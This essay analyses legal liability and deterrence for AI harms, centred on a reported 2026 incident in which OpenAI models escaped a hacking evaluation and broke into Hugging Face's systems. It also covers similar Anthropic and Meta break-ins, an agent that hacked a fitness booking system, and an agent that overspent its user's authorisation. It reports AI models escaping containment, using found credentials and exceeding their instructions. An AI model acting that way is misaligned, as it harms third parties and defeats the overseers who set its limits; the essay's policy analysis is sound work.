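OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no criminal user involved. KQED explains that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) dates their escape to 9 July and the break-in to 11 July. They apparently entered Hugging Face's systems in search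 of the test answers. They carried out about 17,000 actions, and Hugging Face stopped them before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

The known damage was small. The models accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal data, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, and Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models on its platform.

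OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its test records, where it found the three break-ins caused by its misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. Meta then reported a similar case in which one of its models hacked another company during a test. It said that Irregular, the firm running the evaluation, had accidentally given the model internet access (Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*).

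### What a victim company could claim

A negligence claim would begin with OpenAI's precautions, and experts who spoke to Scientific American disagreed about them. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, called the testing "totally normal", though he thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world completely. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the models seemed neither well contained nor well monitored. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following normal practice wouldn't excuse OpenAI if the whole industry was careless. After this escape, developers will also find it harder to argue that the next one was unforeseeable.

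Hugging Face's bigger problem would be the economic loss rule, which usually defeats negligence claims for purely financial losses. After a 2015 gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost sales. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). It saw no sensible way to compensate the businesses while excluding their suppliers, the suppliers' employees and everyone else who lost money as a result.

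Suppose an escaped agent damages a payment company's servers. Repairs cost $400,000, and 5,000 shops lose $2,000 each while the system is down. The payment company has a reasonable claim for the repairs, but the shops will probably recover none of the $10 million they lost. If the agent only copies files, as seems to have happened at Hugging Face, even the company it broke into may be unable to show property damage. Courts disagree about whether deleted or corrupted data counts as property damage.

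There are exceptions. California allows some claims for financial loss if the defendant had a special relationship with the claimant, for example because the defendant's work was meant to benefit the claimant. A company that an agent independently chose to target wouldn't normally qualify.

Hugging Face could also sue OpenAI for trespass to chattels, which covers intentional interference with someone's movable property, including computers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, including at least one after the company had told him to stop. California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim because the emails hadn't damaged its computers or impaired their functioning. Hugging Face would have to prove both such harm and intent, and OpenAI didn't intend its models to access Hugging Face's computers.

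### The federal hacking statute

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over some kinds of hacking. Losses under the Act include the cost of investigating and repairing a breach, so a company can sue even if no property was damaged. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the usual claim requires proof that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

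Intent is again the main obstacle. Cohen and colleagues think a victim could use a provision that covers reckless damage, since OpenAI switched off safeguards while the test environment still had an outside connection. But that provision requires intentional access, even if the damage is only reckless. They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread much further than he expected. That precedent is less helpful here because Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried to contain its models. The statute also rules out civil claims for "the negligent design or manufacture" of software, which OpenAI would surely cite in its defense. In Techdirt's *Negligence stories*, Mike Masnick reports a general consensus that the break-ins probably didn't violate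 the statute.

Perplexity makes a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected, and in March 2026 a trial judge barred the agent from users' Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It described the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*) and held that the user was probably the one "accessing" Amazon when the agent acted.

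The ruling depended on how the agent worked. It sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and received instructions back, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Cooley notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for a company whose servers connect to the website themselves. The court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win and left tort claims open. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw.

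The decision might help Hugging Face a little. OpenAI's test involved no customer who could count as the user, so if an agent is only a tool, OpenAI was the one using it. But Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI intended the access. The ruling is less favorable to ordinary customers. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, worries about the claims that websites could bring against people who send agents to sites whose terms forbid them.

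Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in August that he had no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune. The article mentions no suit by any other victim. Because Hugging Face's losses were so small and its claims are uncertain, a lawsuit might well cost it more than it could win.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

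Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition creates no new claim, so the victim still has to prove negligence or a defect. Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the blame.

In a suit over the July break-in, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by arguing that the models chose to enter Hugging Face on their own. But it could argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to get out, a defense that relies on many of the same facts. AB 316 probably matters most for causation. A criminal's free choice can sometimes relieve a careless company of liability, but the statute prevents the company from treating an AI agent's choice the same way.

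### Dividing the bill among developer, deployer and user

AB 316 doesn't decide how several companies should share a loss. Suppose a start-up builds an AI agent on a frontier model, and a landlord uses it to collect late rent. Nobody tells the agent to lock anyone out, but one January night it changes the code on a tenant's electronic lock. She gets frostbite, and her losses come to $300,000.

One option is vicarious liability, which would treat the agent like an employee and make the landlord pay for harm it caused in the course of its work, even if he was careful. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship turned valves on the dry dock, and the ship partly sank. The government was liable for the damage to the dock because accidents of this general kind were a foreseeable result of having sailors come and go. By that reasoning, the landlord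 would owe the tenant $300,000 because the agent was collecting rent for him.

This rule is simple for the tenant, who needn't find out how the model works. It would also help companies like Hugging Face, because an employer can be liable for an employee's intentional wrongs, so the developer's own lack of intent would matter less. But the law doesn't treat software as capable of committing a tort, so judges would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would be liable. The rule may also burden the wrong company, because the landlord can't retrain the model and the developer, which can, might pay nothing.

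In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would instead examine the record of what the user asked for and what the agent did at each step. If the user controlled every step, the AI was a tool and ordinary product liability applies. If the user and the agent planned the task together, courts would borrow from the rules on independent contractors and professional advice. If the agent changed its goals or took unapproved steps without checking with the user, Yao calls this "autonomous drift" and compares it to an employee who abandons the job for a purpose of his own. Employers aren't usually liable for harm caused that way, so the developer would be the more natural defendant, under strict product liability.

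In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had authorised it to contact people but not to spend that money, and the log would show where it exceeded his instructions. In the tenant's case, a log might similarly show that the landlord asked only for reminders. If the log showed that he had approved "any steps necessary", he should probably bear more of the loss.

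Yao's proposal fits the way disputes over agents arise, and it uses evidence that a jury can understand. But the developer or the start-up usually controls the log and decides what it records. They could also protect themselves by asking the user to confirm every trivial step, until he stops reading and approves the dangerous one. The proposal adds little when the developer is also the user, as in OpenAI's test, because the log could show what the models did but there would be no customer to share the blame.

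Companies can also divide the cost by contract. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to reimburse another for certain claims. Meta and Irregular, for example, could have agreed in advance which of them would pay for a failed test. Such a clause doesn't bind the victim, so the company that Meta's model hacked could still sue either or both of them.

Suppose a jury assigns 50% of the blame for the tenant's frostbite to the developer, 30% to the start-up and 20% to the landlord, and each has to pay only its own share. The developer owes her $150,000, the start-up $90,000 and the landlord $60,000. But the start-up had promised, in exchange for access to the model, to reimburse the developer for any claim involving the start-up's product. The start-up therefore has to pay $240,000, and the developer, which the jury blamed most, ends up paying nothing.

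If the start-up has only $100,000, the clause can hurt the tenant too. The developer has to pay her $150,000 in any case, but it can then demand that money from the start-up, and she may have to compete with the developer for what the start-up has left.

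## Whether disasters change companies' conduct through liability

Liability makes AI safer only if the prospect of paying damages changes what companies do, however courts divide the loss. No frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe, so most of the evidence comes from oil spills, fires and other disasters. Liability might make the responsible company more careful or frighten its competitors into taking more care. A disaster can also lead lawmakers to rewrite the rules, and they have sometimes done so in the companies' favour.

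### Companies that paid

Exxon is probably the best example of a company that reformed. In March 1989 its tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up and about $1 billion more to settle with the federal and state governments. Compensation for fishermen and other private claimants came to $507.5 million. A jury added $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, but the Supreme Court cut this to $507.5 million in 2008.

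In the early 1990s, long before the courts settled the punitive damages, Exxon introduced a single safety management system for all its operations. It hasn't had a comparable spill since. The clean-up bill, the early settlements and the public anger must have mattered more than the final judgment.

BP and the California utility PG&E both paid for one disaster and then caused a worse one. BP set aside $1.6 billion for claims after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. Five years later, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and the well leaked for 87 days. The second disaster cost BP about $65 billion in total.

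PG&E paid more than $500 million to victims of a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno in 2010, and regulators imposed a further $1.6 billion in penalties. In November 2018 a worn hook on one of its old transmission towers broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later and settled its wildfire claims for $25.5 billion. It paid the individual victims partly in its own shares, and the trust set up for them has been able to pay only about 70% of each approved claim.

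In both cases the earlier payments were for harm caused by a different part of the business. BP's refinery managers didn't design its offshore wells, and safer gas pipes don't stop power lines from starting fires. An AI developer that pays compensation over a teenager's suicide may likewise become much better at handling distressed users without doing anything to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons.

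PG&E changed more after the bankruptcy. It began burying power lines and installed switches that cut the current almost instantly when something touches a line. By its own count, the switches reduced fires from those lines by 68% in 2022. It also shut off the power in dangerous weather, which left more than two million people without electricity in October 2019. California's Supreme Court later held that customers couldn't sue PG&E for negligence over such shutoffs. The company therefore had a much stronger financial reason to prevent fires than to keep the power on. Similarly, a developer liable for harmful answers might make its model refuse too many harmless questions.

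### Competitors and suppliers

After Deepwater Horizon, Exxon, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion in July 2010 to equipment for capping a leaking deepwater well. They had seen what BP was paying. But the government had also suspended deepwater drilling and was about to require companies to show they could contain a blowout, so nobody can say how much they would have spent out of fear of lawsuits alone.

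Asbestos is a less encouraging case. American consumption peaked in 1973, the year in which a federal appeals court upheld an insulation worker's claim against the manufacturers, and fell by more than 90% over the next two decades. Regulation also contributed to the decline, which came too late for many workers because asbestos diseases take decades to appear. Some manufacturers had known of the danger since the 1930s. The largest of them, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and its trust now pays 5.1% of the value of each claim. A 2005 RAND study estimated that companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion on asbestos claims by 2002, and that claimants received 42% of it.

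Companies can also respond to liability by leaving a market. DuPont supplied about five cents' worth of Teflon for each jaw implant another company made. When the implants failed and the manufacturer went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont. It won almost all the cases, but its defence cost tens of millions of dollars, and DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of new implants then fell by about a third relative to other medical devices. A frontier developer might refuse to sell to small medical companies instead of making its model safer for patients.

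### How lawmakers respond

After a disaster, legislators face angry victims and often a company or industry they don't want to lose. The resulting laws have been mixed, sometimes within a single statute.

| Disaster | What widened liability | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made polluters pay without proof of fault and covered lost profits | It kept limits on the total, though much higher ones for ships |
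| Asbestos claims, 1970s onward | Courts allowed claims against manufacturers | In 1994 Congress let bankruptcy courts send future claims to trusts |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Nothing comparable | Congress capped the airlines' liability at their insurance |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Regulators raised the $75 million limit on damages to about $134 million | A bill to abolish the limit passed the House but not the Senate |
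| Camp Fire, 2018 | Nothing comparable | A $21 billion state fund now pays wildfire claims, and utilities have to repay only part of them |

A rule like the Oil Pollution Act's would have helped the 5,000 shops in the earlier example of a damaged payment company. The Act lets people recover lost profits even when the oil damaged someone else's property, so a hotel can claim for cancelled bookings after a spill ruins a public beach. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, it raised the usual federal limit on liability from $15 million to $120 million. The limit does not apply if the owner was grossly negligent or caused the spill by breaking a federal safety rule.

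The Act also required double hulls, so it is hard to credit liability for later improvements. In a 2011 study of vessel accidents, Yip, Talley and Jin estimated that a double hull reduced the average tanker spill by 62%.

Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability. The same statute gave them $5 billion in cash, offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees and created a fund for the victims. The fund paid out about $7 billion of taxpayers' money, and 97% of the families of the dead accepted payment and gave up the right to sue the airlines. The liability shield that OpenAI supported in Illinois would have taken away claims without creating a fund.

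The airlines were victims of the hijackers, while most people blamed Exxon and BP for their spills. Politicians might make a similar distinction after an AI catastrophe. A developer whose model had helped a foreign terrorist could present itself as a second victim and ask for protection. A developer whose own agent had escaped during a careless test would have a harder time doing so.

### What studies of deterrence have measured

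Economists estimate how liability affects companies' conduct by comparing companies or states before and after a change in the law. These comparisons are better evidence than individual disasters, which don't reveal what companies would have done without liability.

Akey and Appel (2021) studied how liability affects industrial pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others, because some appeals courts had been stricter with parent companies. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection, compared with those whose legal position stayed the same. The evidence pointed to lower spending on pollution control rather than higher production. This is good evidence that liability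 can affect a company's spending on safety, and that a large company may take less care if it can leave the risk with a subsidiary.

Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas producers in Texas supports the case for compulsory insurance. The state had required producers to buy cover that made it harder to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Small producers then did less environmental damage and pumped less oil and gas, and most of their lost production moved to larger companies with better records. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) estimated that attempts to avoid liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American companies by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Together, the findings suggest that the companies most likely to escape payment respond to liability by avoiding it rather than by reducing harm, unless they have to show that they can pay.

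Research on doctors is less consistent. Zabinski and Black found that patient safety gradually worsened in five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005. Other studies of such caps have found little effect on the quality of care.

The best-known study on the other side concerns small aircraft. In 1994 Congress barred most product liability claims against manufacturers over planes that were more than 18 years old and had fewer than 20 seats. The bar immediately applied to about 65% of the small planes in use. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) compares planes just over the age limit with otherwise similar planes just under it, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. In the version published in 2012, the end of the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's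 *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

The paper attributes the fall in accidents to owners and pilots taking more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Suppose a crash costs $1 million and the owner expects to recover 80% of that from the manufacturer. A $300 inspection would lower the chance of a crash by 0.1 percentage points, which prevents $1,000 of expected loss but saves the owner only $200, so he skips it. If he can't sue, the inspection saves him the full $1,000 and he pays for it. The data fit this explanation, since pilots of the older planes wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. They also flew less, so part of the fall in accidents may reflect fewer flights.

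This study can't show that liability fails to make manufacturers safer, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The manufacturers had built the planes at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them, which is why Helland and Tabarrok could isolate the owners' behaviour. The 1994 statute also preserved claims by people on the ground and claims against manufacturers that had concealed a danger from the regulator, as AVweb's *GARA* notes.

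For AI, the aviation result matters most for companies that deploy agents. A landlord who knows that the developer will pay for any harm has less reason to check which permissions he gives his rent-collecting AI agent. The result has very little bearing on someone who catches a disease that a terrorist made with a model's help, since she has no practical way to protect herself. A developer that hosts its own model can also change it at any time, unlike the maker of a plane built in 1970. The pollution studies are therefore a better guide to developers' behaviour, at least for losses that developers could afford to pay.

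### What chatbot companies changed after the suits

The lawsuits over suicides are the closest test so far of liability for AI developers. None has produced a judgment on what care a chatbot company owes, so any effect on companies' conduct so far has come from the threat of a judgment, the cost of litigation or the settlements.

| Date | Pressure on the company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI | The same day, it announces tighter filters for minors and a reminder after an hour of use |
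| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Within days, it announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
| Early August 2025 | Months of press reports about users' delusions | OpenAI adds reminders to take breaks |
| Late August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | The same day, it admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promises parental controls |
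| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions both companies, and bereaved parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI launches parental controls and announces a system to estimate users' ages |
| October 2025 | California regulates companion chatbots, and two senators propose banning them for minors | Character.AI says that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |

The timing strongly suggests that the suits had some effect. OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for almost three years without parental controls and launched them about a month after the Raines sued. Their complaint had asked the court to order parental controls, age checks and the automatic ending of conversations about self-harm. OpenAI didn't adopt the last of these.

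However, a lawsuit over a child's death also attracts press coverage. Character.AI announced its first changes on the day newspapers reported Garcia's suit, so it had to reassure parents as well as prepare a defence. When it later made its largest change, ending open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. By then minors made up less than a tenth of its users, by the company's own estimate, so it had less to lose than it might seem.

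Meta offers a rough comparison. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an inquiry, and about two weeks later Meta said it would train the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. No bereaved family had sued over those guidelines. Meta's lawyers already had liability in mind because the company was fighting thousands of suits over social media, but the episode suggests that publicity and political pressure can produce similar changes without a new lawsuit.

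OpenAI's response to the Tumbler Ridge shooting also came before the victims' suits. In February 2026, within weeks of the attack, the company told the Canadian government that it would refer dangerous users to the police more often. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but the immediate pressure came from ministers.

The states' suits show the same overlap. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the attorneys general are following the strategy that won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI answered that it already had parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, the month of Meta's settlement. OpenAI may have been learning from Meta's payment, or it may have already planned the product for a year.

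The changes have mostly been cheap, visible and specific to the alleged harm. They are evidence that developers respond to pressure over individual injuries, but they don't show that the same pressure would make developers delay a valuable model to reduce a small chance of catastrophe.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to the risks to its business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares this with a SpaceX filing that devotes 38 of more than 250 pages to risks. An expert on share offerings told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), so the length of Anthropic's list doesn't prove that its managers worry much about lawsuits.

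According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's prospectus names liability, regulatory costs and lost customer trust together as consequences of a severe incident. If Anthropic's own lawyers group these pressures together, outsiders will struggle to separate their effects. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company also disclosed an investigative demand from the FTC and uncapped promises to reimburse others. Such promises could make Anthropic pay for some harms even where a court has held its customer responsible.

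Anthropic also warns that an incident at any frontier developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, Ortutay reports. This risk gives careful companies a reason to want stricter rules for their competitors. It also slightly weakens each company's incentive to invest in safety, since a developer can spend heavily on it and still suffer for another company's mistake.

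### When a safety delay costs sales now

According to EconoTimes, the prospectus also warns that delaying or withholding a model for more safety tests could hurt Anthropic's competitive position. The loss from a delay is immediate and fairly certain, while any liability judgment would come years later, if at all.

Suppose a month of extra tests would cost a developer $300 million in sales and reduce the chance of a $10 billion judgment by four percentage points. The tests would save the developer $400 million on average, but that saving is worth only about $200 million today if the judgment would take five years and the company discounts future costs by 15% a year. A company that cared only about money would then release the model on schedule, even though it could afford the judgment.

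Competition can spread this behaviour. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one developer's irresponsible practices could weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial pressure can set off a race to the bottom and make AI more dangerous. Anthropic is a leading competitor in that race. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a single fortnight in June, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown in frontier development, released new flagship models and filed to sell shares.

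A frontier developer may believe that it would lose its lead if it delayed by a few months. Oil companies and airlines compete too, but a tanker owner who waits for a storm to pass doesn't usually lose the market. Liability would have to be very large, or come much faster, to persuade such a developer to wait.

### After the first catastrophe

BP survived a $65 billion bill because it was one of the world's largest companies and could sell assets. An AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. The responsible company might then disappear before it could reform, leaving only its competitors and legislators to learn from the disaster. Competitors would learn less from liability than from the disaster itself, because they would know that damages beyond what they own would cost them nothing extra.

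Courts might also refuse to impose the full amount on a company that could pay it. Van der Merwe and his co-authors note that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair or undesirable. Congress gave the airlines this kind of relief before most families could have hired a lawyer, while the asbestos companies got it only after years of litigation.

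Evidence could also be hard to obtain. Investigators of the Camp Fire could recover the broken hook, but investigators of an AI disaster would need logs, test results and perhaps the exact version of the model, most of which the developer would control. *Catastrophic Liability* notes that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. According to Axios, more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the break-in at Hugging Face. Such requests help only if someone knows that an incident has happened and which company to ask. Requiring developers to keep the records of every frontier model for ten years would cost little compared with training such a model.

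Governments may also want to keep a developer in business. The United States protected its airlines because the economy needed them, and it might likewise protect a company whose models ran its cyberdefences. Competition with China would strengthen the case for doing so. But voters could oppose this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans and that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, see the midterm elections as a sign that the public is unhappy with AI. President Trump could still veto what they pass. Whether a disaster led to wider liability or a rescue would depend partly on who was in power at the time.

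### Whether smaller incidents give enough warning

Liability works best when a company can learn from small accidents that resemble large ones. Airlines have such accidents, and so do chatbot companies, which handle millions of conversations a day. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Nobody is likely to sue over a lost place in a fitness class, but the same behavior could do far more harm in a hospital's booking system.

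The July 2026 break-ins were a more serious warning. Citing Anthropic's prospectus, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that four of the company's models were involved. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

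OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, so the warning spread without any damages claim. The warning covers only part of the danger. Developers have learned that they need to isolate their tests properly, and an insurer or a jury can now hold them to that. But the models in these incidents were doing what their developers had asked, in the wrong place. A model hiding its own goals might cause no small accidents first, and then neither lawsuits nor publicity would give anyone a reason to act before a large one.
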